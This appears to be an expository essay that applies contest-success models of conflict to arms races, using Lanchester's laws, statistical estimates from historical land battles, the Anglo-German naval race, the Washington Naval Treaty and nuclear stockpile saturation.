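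When the technology is also useful for weapons, the leader may want to keep it from a rival. Camacho and colleagues show that a very poor rival spends everything it has on arms, so any improvement in its technology makes the leader worse off. The rival does this when it has less than a third of the leader's effective resources if everything is at stake, but only below about 1.3 per cent if the stake is 5 per cent. The paper's data on cross-border patents from 1995 to 2018 fit this reasoning. Where there was conflict, measured by sanctions, fewer patents flowed from leaders to countries far behind than between other pairs. But patents are an indirect measure, and they don't show whether fear of a rival's arms was the reason.

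### When one side comes to dominate

These examples describe a single round of competition. Hirshleifer also asked whether rivals could keep competing indefinitely under anarchy, which he defined as a system where participants seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Examples in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* include struggles between states, gang warfare in Chicago during Prohibition, claim jumping in the California gold rush and fights between male elephant seals. Such a system can be orderly, with each participant dividing its effort between production and fighting. It can also collapse into a formless state he called "amorphy", or give way to a hierarchy.

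Anarchy lasts only if decisiveness (m) is low enough. Suppose two rivals fight over resources, and both always put the same fraction of their resources into arms. A lead of 60 to 40 in resources then gives the same lead in arms. At m = 0.5, the next division of resources is 55 to 45 and the one after that is 53 to 47, so the lead fades. At m = 2, the divisions are 69 to 31, then 84 to 16, then 96 to 4. The dividing line is m = 1, above which the lead grows with each round.

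The paradox of power works against this, because a poorer side that can raise its arms share may recover. Suppose that, in the earlier example with resources of 140 and 60, each side's income determines its share of resources in the next round. The gap closes after one round at m = 1, but at m = 5 the richer side's share rises from 70 to 76 and then 85 per cent. Hirshleifer expected this widening gap unless m is fairly low.

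Anarchy also breaks down if incomes fall below what the participants need to survive. The two conditions are connected, because more decisive conflict leaves less to live on. If each side has resources of 100 and all output is at stake, each side's income is 100/(1 + m). If each needs 40 to survive, neither survives once m is above 1.5, even if the two are evenly matched.

Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, puts the breakdown in Hirshleifer's model at a value of m above 1. This result assumes that each side acts as a single person. In a group, members must be persuaded to fight even though others share the gains. When the model includes this problem, fighting and production can coexist at high values of m too, although the balance is easier to upset. Hirshleifer's threshold therefore applies to unified rivals and may not hold for states with divided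 populations.

When decisiveness (m) rises, close rivals spend more on arms at first, but if one of them then becomes dominant, the race may end and spending may fall. A rivalry that stays close for decades suggests that m is moderate or that little is at stake in each round, though outside forces such as allies could also keep the sides level.

### Destruction, bargaining and more rivals

The basic model has no damage from war, no negotiations and only two sides. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add damage by supposing that fighting destroys a fixed fraction of output. This does not change arms spending, because it reduces the value of winning and the value of the output given up for arms in the same proportion. At m = 1, each side still puts half its resources into arms even if war would destroy half the remaining output, and its expected income falls from 50 to 25. The result holds only if the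 fraction destroyed does not depend on how heavily the sides are armed, which is a poor assumption for nuclear weapons.

The destruction war causes gives both sides a reason to settle, as does any dislike of risk. But if they divide output according to their chances of winning a war, they arm as much as if they expected to fight. Settling then saves the output that war would have destroyed, but not the resources spent on arms. Some other ways of dividing output would reduce arming.

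Garfinkel and Skaperdas also explain why rivals might fight when settling would make both better off today. A victory can weaken an opponent for years, whereas a settlement has to be renewed under the threat of war, with both sides paying for arms each time. A side that cares enough about the future may therefore prefer to fight now, even if neither side has miscalculated or has secret information.

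The share of output spent on arms rises with the number of rivals if each one fights for itself. With n equal economies and all output at stake, the share under the ratio form is m(n − 1)/(1 + m(n − 1)). At m = 1 it rises from 50 per cent for two economies to 67 per cent for three and 80 per cent for five. With a stake of 5 per cent, the shares are 2.5, 3.3 and 4 per cent, still below the 5 per cent limit set by the stake. Alliances can offset part of this increase. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that forming groups tends to make conflict less severe than if everyone competed alone, even when members later fight over how to divide the winnings.

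For a growing economy, the model's largest omission may be investment. The model takes resources as given, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that conflict draws investment towards arms and discourages innovation, so its costs build up over time. Skaperdas describes work by the economist Francisco Gonzalez in which countries reject a free and better civilian technology because adopting it would put them at a disadvantage against rivals. Conflict can therefore hold back growth even while the arms share stays constant.

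## Land battles since 1600: how far numbers decide

Every spending level calculated so far depends on decisiveness, m, which is an assumed value in the models. We can try to measure m using land battles, because historians have recorded the winner and the size of both armies for hundreds of them. But the best-known theory of how numbers decide a battle implies no finite value of m.

### Lanchester's laws

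Frederick Lanchester proposed his equations in 1914 to show why modern armies gain so much from concentrating their forces. Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, explains the reasoning. Lanchester thought of ancient combat as a series of duels, in which extra soldiers did not change the rate at which the two sides exchanged losses. With modern weapons, many soldiers can aim at one target, so each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it:

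dx1/dt = −r2·x2

dx2/dt = −r1·x1

*Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) shows that r1·x1² − r2·x2² stays the same throughout a fight, where x1 and x2 are the sizes of the armies and r1 and r2 are the rates at which one soldier on each side hits the enemy. Side 1 wins if this number is positive, and side 2 wins if it is negative. An army's strength is therefore its soldiers' effectiveness times the square of their number, which is why this is called the square law. An army half the size of its enemy needs soldiers four times as effective to match it.

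Suppose 1,000 soldiers fight 800 of the same quality, and each soldier hits one enemy every 100 minutes. In the first minute the larger army loses 8 soldiers and the smaller one loses 10, so the ratio between them rises from 1.250 to 1.256. The ratio keeps rising, and when the smaller army is down to 400, the larger one still has about 721. The difference between the squares of the two armies' sizes stays constant at 1,000² − 800² = 360,000, so when the smaller army is destroyed, the larger one has √360,000 = 600 soldiers left, having lost 400. If the larger army could fight the enemy as two separate groups of 400, one after the other, it would lose only about 175.

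Lanchester's linear law describes soldiers who fire into an area without seeing their targets. An army's losses then depend on its own size too, because a crowded area gives the enemy more to hit:

dx1/dt = −r2·x1·x2

dx2/dt = −r1·x1·x2

Now r1·x1 − r2·x2 stays constant, so each army in the example loses 800 soldiers and the larger one ends with 200. As *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out, numbers make up for poor skills much less easily than under the square law. An army half the size of its enemy needs soldiers only twice as effective to match it.

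Both laws are deterministic, which corresponds to an infinite m, so the square in the square law does not mean that m is 2. Under either law, 1,001 soldiers always beat 1,000 of the same quality. Under the square law, about 45 of the 1,001 survive.

### Adding chance to the equations

The same equations give smoother odds if casualties occur at random. *Theory of Combat* calculates these odds one casualty at a time, working up from the smallest possible fights. Under the square law with soldiers of equal quality, the next casualty falls on side 2 with probability x1/(x1 + x2). Three soldiers then beat two with probability 0.78, and six beat four with probability 0.86, but 1,001 beat 1,000 with probability only 0.52. Hwang therefore considers it misleading to read Lanchester's laws as saying that the larger side always wins. The deterministic equations are a good approximation only when the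 armies are large and unevenly matched.

But this kind of luck fades quickly as armies grow. Sixty soldiers beat 40 more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Between equal armies, m in the random version is roughly twice the square root of the number of soldiers on each side, or about 60 for armies of 1,000 and about 200 for armies of 10,000. If large battles turn out to have a low m, the noise would have to come from things that affect a whole army at once, such as surprise, panic or a bad plan, rather than from individual hits and misses.

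### Estimates of decisiveness

Hwang estimated m from 315 battles in the historian Gaston Bodart's 1908 catalogue. Of these, 137 belong to the War of the Spanish Succession and the Great Northern War, which began around 1700, although Hwang calls them all seventeenth-century battles. The average army had about 21,000 soldiers.

A battle always has one winner and one loser, so Hwang recorded each battle from one side, chosen at random. Hwang used a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of winning change with the ratio of the two armies' numbers, adjusting for which armies were fighting and in which war. The estimate of m was 0.70, with a standard error of 0.12 (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.5 to 0.9). Recording every battle from both sides gave 0.80. At m = 0.70, an army with a three-to-two advantage in numbers wins 57 per cent of the time, and one with a two-to-one advantage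 wins 62 per cent.

Hwang's estimate implies that an army facing an enemy twice its size wins more than a third of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the views of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general and military theorist. In passages quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios in Conventional Combat* (2017), Clausewitz wrote that even the most talented general in modern Europe would struggle to defeat an enemy twice as strong. He accepted only two exceptions, Frederick the Great's victories at Leuthen and Rossbach. However, Clausewitz was thinking of famous battles between main armies, while Bodart's catalogue also includes fights over garrisons.

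For the Second World War, Hwang used 188 engagements from a 1987 book by Trevor Dupuy, whose organization compiled the main database of historical battles. Hwang estimated m at 3.42, with a standard error of 0.68. At that value, a side with a three-to-two advantage wins 80 per cent of the time, and a side with a two-to-one advantage wins 91 per cent.

The two estimates measure effort differently, so the fivefold gap between them does not show that industrial weapons made battle five times as decisive. The estimate for the early battles uses the number of soldiers, while the one for the Second World War engagements uses Dupuy's ratio of "combat power", which also accounts for factors such as weapons and terrain. Better measurement alone would raise m, because some of what counts as noise in a comparison of numbers becomes part of effort.

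Hwang also used the early battles to estimate ρ, the elasticity of augmentation, which is 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form. The estimate was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, and four alternative versions of the analysis gave values between 1.00 and 1.28. The difference form fitted the battles clearly worse than the ratio form. Hwang could not compare the two forms for the Second World War because Dupuy's book gives only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, not the amount each side had.

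Hwang (2012) relates the estimates to military spending and to the choice between settlement and war. In the guns-and-butter model with 5 per cent of output at stake, m = 0.70 implies that equal rivals spend 1.8 per cent of their resources on arms, while m = 3.42 allows an average of up to 5 per cent. It is uncertain whether this share changes as economies grow, because the confidence interval for ρ runs from about 0.7, where the share would rise, to about 1.55, where it would fall.

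### Numbers, leadership and technology

Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, used Dupuy's data on battles from 1600 to 1973 to compare troop numbers with other causes of victory. Jia and Skaperdas reproduce their estimates of how much each factor adds to an attacker's chance of winning. The estimates start from the average battle, in which attackers outnumbered defenders by 2.16 to one. Raising that ratio by one adds about 5 percentage points. An advantage in leadership adds 45 points, morale 27, intelligence 26, logistics 20 and surprise 14. Technology and training have no significant effect.

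Rotte and Schmidt conclude that numerical superiority has remained crucial throughout history. The effect is statistically clear but not large. If attackers win about 65 per cent of the time, a rise of 5 percentage points in their chance of winning for each unit of force ratio corresponds to an m of about 0.5, even lower than Hwang's estimate for the early battles.

The technology score measures one side's advantage over the other, and opponents in the same period often had similar weapons, so the result doesn't show that weapons are unimportant. A weapon that both sides adopt, as both have adopted drones in Ukraine, could change m a great deal without affecting the score.

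A simple count of victories also shows a modest role for numbers. The percentages below come from figures published by the Dupuy Institute.

| Period | Wins by attackers with equal or larger forces | Wins by outnumbered attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1699 | 16 of 23 (70%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| 1700–1799 | 25 of 36 (69%) | 16 of 29 (55%) |
| 1800–1899 | 47 of 85 (55%) | 17 of 37 (46%) |
| 1900–1920 | 69 of 99 (70%) | 13 of 26 (50%) |
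| 1937–1945 | 104 of 137 (76%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| 1967–1973 | 17 of 28 (61%) | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| All periods | 278 of 408 (68%) | 89 of 156 (57%) |

Numbers appear to have mattered most in the Second World War and not at all in the seventeenth century or after 1967. But each period has so few outnumbered attackers that the table is weak evidence of a trend. Across all periods, outnumbered attackers won more than half their battles.

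### Kursk and the Ardennes

Tests of Lanchester's equations check whether troop numbers explain losses, not who wins. They matter here because the argument that battles are very decisive depends on the idea that a larger army destroys a smaller one at an accelerating rate.

Dinges compared models of battle losses using daily records of the Battle of Kursk in 1943 from German and Soviet archives. When Dinges counted only units that were fighting, the linear law explained 62 per cent of the variation in daily losses and the square law 29 per cent. A third rule, in which an army's losses depend only on its own size, explained 54 per cent. All the models fitted worse when they included units that were not fighting.

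Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of these laws fitted either battle well or consistently did better than the others. Jerome Bracken had earlier studied 10 days of the 1944 German offensive in the Ardennes and favoured the linear law. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, added the remaining days and the air sorties, and found that neither of Lanchester's laws fitted. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on land battles, none of which established the square law.

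Some evidence supports the square law. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) applies it to Kursk and Iwo Jima and reports errors of only a few per cent, but these are errors in the size of the armies, which is much easier to predict than daily losses. Kirkpatrick's *How Important are Superior Numbers?* (2021) provides stronger evidence from battles of the American Civil War. The ratio of losses was inversely proportional to the ratio of numbers effectively engaged, so an army with twice as many soldiers in action suffered half the enemy's losses, as the square law predicts.

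Kirkpatrick's result and the better fit for fighting units at Kursk both suggest that numbers matter once soldiers are in action. Much of a general's skill lies in getting soldiers into action and preventing the enemy from using its own as effectively.

### Biddle on force employment

Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) centres on this skill. Biddle calls it force employment, meaning the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its soldiers and weapons. In Hwang's summary, Biddle argues that force employment is a key factor in the outcome of modern wars and can make superior numbers almost irrelevant.

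The implications for an arms race depend on whether a government can buy better force employment. If spending on training and staff colleges reliably produces better tactics, force employment is part of effort. Comparing numbers then leaves out much of what the rivals spend, and m for total spending could be well above 0.7. If good tactics depend mainly on an army's traditions, or on a few gifted commanders, extra money does little to produce them, and m for spending would be low even if m for perfectly measured combat power were high. It is impossible to tell from the battle data which is true, because they cover what armies brought to the field and not what it cost.

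### Problems with the battle data

Dupuy's historians knew who had won when they scored each army's leadership and morale. Jia and Skaperdas warn that a historian might credit the winner with better morale simply because it won. They also cite the political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, who defend the scores on the grounds that such a bias would have produced very strong correlations with victory, while Reiter and Stam found few significant correlations. Rotte and Schmidt's results weaken that defence, because they found significant effects for leadership, morale, intelligence, logistics and surprise, and the effect of leadership was very large.

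Hindsight may also affect estimates of combat power. The Dupuy Institute quotes Dupuy's claim that whenever an outnumbered force won, its combat power was greater than the loser's. If analysts adjust these estimates until they explain the result, the claim is true by construction and the estimated m is too high.

Janice Fain's 1977 study, reprinted by the Dupuy Institute, shows how much the result depends on the way strength is measured. Fain used 60 engagements in Italy to estimate an exponent that should be 0 under the square law and 1 under the linear law. Measuring strength by number of soldiers gave −0.59, which would mean that troops became deadlier as their own side shrank. Using combat power instead gave 0.47.

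Commanders' decisions bias the estimates in the opposite direction, making numbers look less important than they are. An outnumbered general who can avoid battle will usually fight only with some other advantage, such as good ground or a chance of surprise. The outnumbered armies in the data are therefore better placed than outnumbered armies in general, which may be why outnumbered attackers did so well. Commanders also adjust their effort during a battle. Jia and Skaperdas note that a side close to victory may hold back troops, while a side with no hope may stop trying, so the recorded effort is partly an effect of the result as well as a cause of it.

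Soldier counts also measure effort only crudely, and random measurement errors usually make the effect of effort look smaller. Hwang's 0.70 is therefore probably too low, and the 3.42 may be too high. Both estimates could fit a moderate m that has hardly changed since 1600.

### From battles to wars

Governments arm to win wars, and a war may consist of many battles. Suppose one side outnumbers the other three to two in every battle, m is 0.70, and whoever wins most of the battles wins the war. If the outcomes of the battles are independent, the larger side's chance of winning the war rises with the number of battles.

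| Number of battles | Larger side's chance of winning the war | Single-contest m that gives the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 0.67 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 0.76 | 2.9 |
| 101 | 0.92 | 6.2 |

Numbers can thus largely decide a war even when chance strongly affects each battle. For evenly matched sides, 13 independent battles are enough to raise m for the whole war above 2, the point at which rivals for a fixed prize together spend its full value. Hickman (2023) argues in *Engagement-level preponderance and casualties*, using the wars of 1792 to 1815, that attention to great battles obscures the many smaller engagements that also contributed to success.

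The assumption that battles are independent is weak, because many of the things that matter in battle, including commanders, doctrine and intelligence, stay the same for months or years. Suppose that one side has better leadership throughout the war, that each side is equally likely to be the better led, and that this advantage raises its chance of winning each battle by 20 percentage points. The larger side then wins 77 per cent of battles if it is better led and 37 per cent if it isn't, which still averages 57 per cent. Over 101 battles, the luck of individual battles averages out but the leadership advantage doesn't, so the better-led side almost always wins the war and the larger side wins only about half the time.

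Battles also affect one another. An early victory can bring territory, allies and confidence, so a lucky start may decide the war. But defeat can also lead a country to replace its generals or mobilize more of its economy, which gives the side with greater resources more time to use them.

Governments can also stop fighting before luck evens out across battles. Ramsay's *Settling It on the Field* uses data from twentieth-century wars to study how the distribution of power, casualties and battlefield information influence the decision to end a war. If a government makes peace after only two battles, both heavy defeats, the war's outcome depends on luck nearly as much as a single battle's would.

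## The Anglo-German naval race and the Washington treaty

A war on land usually consists of many battles, so luck can even out. Before 1914, many British and German naval officers expected a single battle between their main fleets to decide a war at sea. Battleships took about two years or more to build, so the loser could not replace them in time, and the winner could blockade the loser's ports. Britain had more to lose because it imported more than half its food. Winston Churchill later wrote that Admiral John Jellicoe, the British commander, was the only man who could lose the war in an afternoon.

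Germany began the race with its Navy Laws of 1898 and 1900, which committed it to building a large battle fleet. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, wanted two capital ships (the largest armoured warships) for every three of Britain's. He thought this ratio would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and so force Britain to accept Germany as an equal.

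The plan made sense only if the larger fleet's advantage in numbers did not make its victory too likely. In the ratio form, a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent's wins 40 per cent of the time at m = 1, 23 per cent at m = 3 and almost never at m = 20. Tirpitz also argued that even a victorious Britain would lose so many ships that France or Russia could threaten it. Under Lanchester's square law, 60 ships that destroy 40 of equal quality lose about 15, a quarter of their number. But Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, which removed most of the danger from those two countries.

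### How HMS Dreadnought narrowed the gap

*The Race with No Finish Line* (Skold, 2023) counts 39 first-rate British capital ships in 1898 and 8 German ones. Germany could hardly have closed that gap by building the same kinds of ship. In 1906, however, Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which had ten heavy guns instead of the usual four and was faster than any other battleship. *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* (Sandhaus) explains that the new design made all earlier battleships obsolete, erasing Britain's lead. The Admiralty still had a reason to go first, since other navies, including the American one, were already planning similar ships.

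Suppose, as a made-up example, that Britain has 40 old battleships and 8 new ones, while Germany has 20 old and 7 new. If old and new ships count equally, Britain leads by 48 to 27 and wins 85 per cent of the time at m = 3. If an old ship is worth a fifth of a new one, the lead shrinks to 16 to 11 and Britain's chance of winning falls to 75 per cent. If old ships are worth nothing, its chance falls to 60 per cent, even though neither m nor the number of ships has changed.

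The spending figures below cover new warships and their guns. They come from an Admiralty answer to Parliament in Hansard (1911), the official record of debates. The last column adds up the yearly numbers of new ships of this type, called dreadnoughts, from History Learning's *The Naval Race 1906 to 1914*.

| Financial year | British building, £ million | German building, £ million | German as share of British | Dreadnoughts launched by December, Britain–Germany |
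|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1904–05 | 13.0 | 4.3 | 33% | 0–0 |
| 1905–06 | 11.4 | 4.7 | 42% | 0–0 |
| 1906–07 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 49% | 1–0 |
| 1907–08 | misprinted | 5.9 | – | 4–0 |
| 1908–09 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 91% | 6–4 |
| 1909–10 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 92% | 8–7 |
| 1910–11 | 14.7 | 11.4 | 77% | 11–8 |
| 1911–12 (planned) | 17.6 | 11.7 | 67% | 16–11 |

The count of ships makes the race look closer than it was. It leaves out battlecruisers, which had similar guns but thinner armour, and Britain had more of them. A ship also needed a year or more of work after launch, and Britain had a longer lead in finished ships. Skold, who includes battlecruisers, puts Britain's advantage at two to one in 1910.

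### Spending near parity

At first, France and Russia were bigger naval rivals to Britain than Germany was. According to Hansard (1904), Britain spent £70.0 million on new warships in the nine years to March 1904, France £32.5 million, Russia £28.7 million and Germany £22.2 million. British building then fell by a third between 1904–05 and 1908–09, while German building rose by more than 80 per cent. By then France was on friendly terms with Britain, and Japan had destroyed most of Russia's fleet in 1905.

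In 1908 a new German law raised the building rate from three large ships a year to four. Many people in Britain suspected that Germany was secretly building even faster, and the "Navy Scare" of 1909 followed. *Arms Races in International Politics* (Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, 2016) quotes the courtier Lord Esher, who wanted two British ships for every German one. British building more than doubled in three years, while German building rose by half. This fits the prediction that rivals spend more as they approach parity.

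The burden on either economy was still modest. Skold estimates that the British navy's budget rose from £22.3 million in 1898 to £51.6 million in 1914, and from 1.18 per cent of national output in 1898 to just over 2 per cent in 1913. Total British defence spending rose from 2.2 to 3.2 per cent of output between 1898 and 1913. Germany's rose from 2.3 to 3.7 per cent over the same years, but most of that spending went to the army. Skold's averages imply that the German navy took roughly 0.7 per cent of output between 1899 and 1913.

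The smaller navy therefore placed the lighter burden on its economy, contrary to what the paradox of power would suggest. One reason is that Britain valued the prize more. Defeat at sea could have starved Britain, while Germany was competing mainly for prestige, colonies and protection from a blockade. In the ratio form, rivals who differ only in how much they value a prize spend in proportion to those values. Britain's planned building in 1911–12 was one and a half times Germany's, which by that rule would mean that Britain valued command of the sea one and a half times as much.

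Britain also found it easier to raise the money. Its "People's Budget" of 1909 paid for battleships and old-age pensions with new taxes, and its national debt fell from 34 to 28 per cent of output between 1898 and 1914. Germany's parliament resisted new taxes, so the government borrowed. Its debt doubled over the same period, though only to about 10 per cent of output.

### Germany turns back to its army

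In the winter of 1911–12, the German government moved its priority from dreadnoughts to the army. According to Skold, the navy received 66 per cent of the increase in German defence spending in 1911, 8.8 per cent in 1912 and 1.8 per cent in 1913. By 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers built or under construction, against Germany's 26.

This looks like the discouragement the theory predicts when one side pulls ahead. The effect should be large if both sides think the contest is highly decisive. If one of two rivals for a prize worth 100 comes to value it at 67, average total spending falls from 100 to about 56 in the all-pay auction, but only from 50 to 40 at m = 1.

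Actual spending did not fall like that. German naval spending grew more slowly, while British spending kept rising until the war. The Churchill Archives Centre judges that Britain was "on top of things by 1913", yet both countries continued their programmes. One explanation is that Britain had pulled ahead mainly in ships still under construction. Among capital ships afloat, Skold puts Britain's lead at only 1.48 to one in 1914, so Germany had just reached Tirpitz's two-thirds ratio. Another is that Britain had less reason to cut back because it could not be sure of its lead. The scare of 1909 had shown how little it trusted its information about German shipyards.

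Germany also had reasons to change course that were unrelated to losing at sea. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, traces the decision directly to the Agadir crisis of 1911, a dispute over Morocco in which the German navy had seemed useless for pressuring other countries. Russia's army was also recovering from its defeat by Japan. Germany was still willing to compete in an arms race, since its total defence spending jumped from 2.8 to 3.7 per cent of output in 1913, but it had moved its money to the race on land, where it thought extra spending would do more good.

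### Strategy, domestic politics or industry

Historians disagree about what drove the naval race. Some emphasize strategy, with each country responding to the other's ships. *From the great illusion to the Great War* (Eloranta, 2007) supports this view, using data on sixteen countries from 1870 to 1913 to show that governments responded rationally to threats from perceived enemies. But many historians of the Royal Navy think Germany mattered less to British policy than the traditional account suggests. Until well after 1906, Britain was also planning for war with France and Russia, trying to save money and looking for new technology (1914-1918-online).

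Other accounts look for causes within the two countries. Political parties, newspapers and navy leagues turned battleships into symbols of national strength, and Kaiser Wilhelm II and his advisers hoped that a great fleet would ease their problems at home. Shipbuilders also had an interest in the race. Stevenson reports that Krupp, Europe's largest arms firm, made more profit from naval guns than from army guns.

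Domestic politics probably explains the start of the race better than its later course. No enemy forced Germany to build a battle fleet in 1898. But German shipyards and the Navy League wanted battleships in 1912 as much as they had in 1908, and the government put the army first anyway. Domestic politics complicates a contest model because a government may gain votes or jobs from a battleship even if the fleet never wins anything. Those gains offset part of the ship's cost, so rivals may spend more than command of the sea is worth.

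### Jutland

The two main fleets met off the Danish coast on 31 May 1916. Britain had 37 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, and Germany had 21. If ships of equal quality had fought to the end under the square law, Britain would have destroyed all 21 and lost six or seven. In fact, Britain lost three battlecruisers, while Germany lost one battlecruiser and one older battleship. About 6,100 British and 2,550 German sailors died, and the German fleet escaped during the night.

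Mist, smoke and bad signalling made the battle's outcome depend more on chance, but the commanders' choices also mattered. The outnumbered Germans turned away as soon as they came under fire from the main British line. Jellicoe turned away too when German destroyers attacked with torpedoes, because he would not risk his fleet for the chance of a bigger victory. Both sides were unwilling to fight a fleet battle to the finish because they believed it could decide the war.

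Numbers still mattered at sea. The German fleet returned to port, and the British blockade continued. Skold calls the battle a disappointment for the Royal Navy but proof that the German fleet could not win a favourable decision. Britain's larger fleet gave it control of the surface without a decisive victory, so decisiveness may have been high in the contest for the blockade even though it was low in the battle. One battle is not enough to estimate m for either contest.

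Britain's large lead in battleships gave it control of the surface, but that control was also worth less than people had expected before the war, because Germany could compete with submarines instead. In February 1917 Germany resumed sinking merchant ships without warning, as it had done for part of 1915, and Britain's battleships could do little to stop the submarines.

### The Washington treaty

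After the war, the United States, Britain and Japan began planning even larger and more expensive battleships. They agreed to stop in February 1922, when they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy could have 175,000 tons each. The treaty also banned almost all new capital ships for ten years and limited later ones to 35,000 tons each, and the signatories scrapped dozens of ships they had already built or started.

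Under the ratio form, a lead of five to three gives the larger fleet a 0.63 chance of winning at m = 1 and a 0.82 chance at m = 3. Cutting both fleets in proportion leaves these chances unchanged, but under the difference form it improves the weaker side's chance.

Japan had wanted seven ships for every ten American ones. At m = 3, this ratio would have given it a 0.26 chance of winning instead of 0.18. It accepted the lower ratio partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific. An American fleet would then have to fight far from a good harbour, which shifted the offence-defence balance in Japan's favour.

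Battleships suited this kind of agreement because a country needed years and a very large shipyard to build one and could hardly hide it. The treaty named the ships each country could keep and included no inspections. A ship's weight was harder to check than its existence, and in the 1930s Germany and Italy both built battleships well above their declared tonnage.

Naval spending fell sharply. The United States spent about $650 million on its navy in the year to June 1921 and about $330 million two years later. Britain's naval budget dropped from about £80 million in 1921–22 to less than £60 million the following year, and it stayed near that level for a decade. The treaty caused only part of the fall, because both countries were already cutting their wartime forces. *Hegemonic Overreach in the British Empire* argues that British politicians also cut naval budgets to please voters who disliked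 military spending and to pay for welfare.

### Cruisers and the end of the system

The treaty limited cruisers, which were smaller and faster than battleships, to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it did not limit their number. All five countries soon began building cruisers close to the maximum size. Britain, the United States and Japan tried and failed to extend the limits in Geneva in 1927, largely because Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. In London in 1930, the same three countries agreed on limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy rejected them.

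Aircraft carriers were another way around the limits on battleships. The treaty capped total carrier tonnage, but it let the United States and Japan turn some unfinished capital ships into carriers. It did not limit aircraft, which improved quickly. By 1941 carriers could sink battleships from far beyond gun range, so battleships, which the negotiators had counted most carefully, were no longer the best measure of a fleet's strength.

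The system broke down because Japan stopped accepting its lower ratio. Japanese naval officers resented it, and the armed forces gained power after the invasion of Manchuria in 1931. Japan demanded equality with the United States and Britain, announced in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and was free of all limits by the end of 1936. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

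Leaving the treaty did not improve Japan's long-term position, because the United States had a far larger economy and had not even built all the ships the treaties allowed. In 1940 Congress approved a 70 per cent expansion of the American navy. Japan could not match it, and over the next few years the ratio would have become much worse for Japan than the 5:3 it had rejected.

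## The nuclear arms race

Japan cared whether it had six or seven battleships for every ten American ones because the ratio changed its chance of winning. The number of nuclear weapons largely stops mattering once each side has assured retaliation, or second-strike capability, which means it can lose most of its weapons in a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. A larger arsenal then no longer lets the attacker win. This is an example of saturation, the point beyond which more arms hardly change the outcome.

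### How extra warheads lose their value

Suppose a country can deter its enemy only if at least 100 of its warheads would survive a surprise attack, and each warhead has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. If the warheads survive independently of one another, the chance that at least 100 survive rises steeply and then levels off as the country builds more warheads.

| Warheads before the attack | Average number of survivors | Chance that at least 100 survive |
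|---|---|---|
| 800 | 80 | 1% |
| 900 | 90 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 52% |
| 1,100 | 110 | 85% |
| 1,200 | 120 | 98% |
| 1,300 | 130 | 99.8% |

Going from 900 warheads to 1,000 raises the chance by 37 percentage points, but going from 1,200 to 1,300 raises it by about two, and the next hundred add almost nothing.

The ratio form has no such limit. At m = 1, it gives a country with 30,000 warheads a 99 per cent chance of beating one with 300. But if 100 of those 300 would survive any attack, the country with the larger arsenal cannot win in any useful sense. A nuclear contest can therefore be very decisive when arsenals are small and vulnerable, but hardly decisive when they are large and well hidden.

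In 1968, the US Defense Department made a similar calculation for actual targets. It estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill 74 million Soviet citizens and destroy 76 per cent of Soviet industry. Doubling the number to 800 would raise deaths to 96 million but industrial damage only to 77 per cent. Yet the US stockpile had peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, and the Soviet one reached about 40,000 in 1986.

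These totals make the race look more expensive than it was. Many of the warheads were for short-range weapons such as artillery shells and depth charges, and warheads were cheap compared with the bombers, missiles and submarines that carried them. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review puts nuclear forces at about 17 per cent of the US defence budget in the early 1960s and 11 per cent in the 1980s. In the early 1960s, nuclear forces took about 1.5 per cent of national output, and the military as a whole took roughly 9 per cent. The Brookings Institution's *Atomic Audit* (1998), which also counts air defence and warhead production, puts the nuclear share at 29 per cent of US military spending from 1940 to 1996.

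### Why the stockpiles kept growing

One reason was counterforce targeting, which means aiming at the enemy's weapons instead of its cities. Each new enemy missile silo is then another target, so the number of warheads a country wants rises with its enemy's arsenal. If a warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo, firing one at each of 1,000 silos leaves about 200 intact. Firing two at each leaves about 40, and three leaves about eight.

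There is a long-running dispute over whether going from 200 to 40 is worthwhile. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described the two positions in an 80,000 Hours interview published in 2026. Most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's weapons would be pointless, since the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is much better than losing 20. On the second view, more weapons remain useful well beyond the number needed for assured retaliation.

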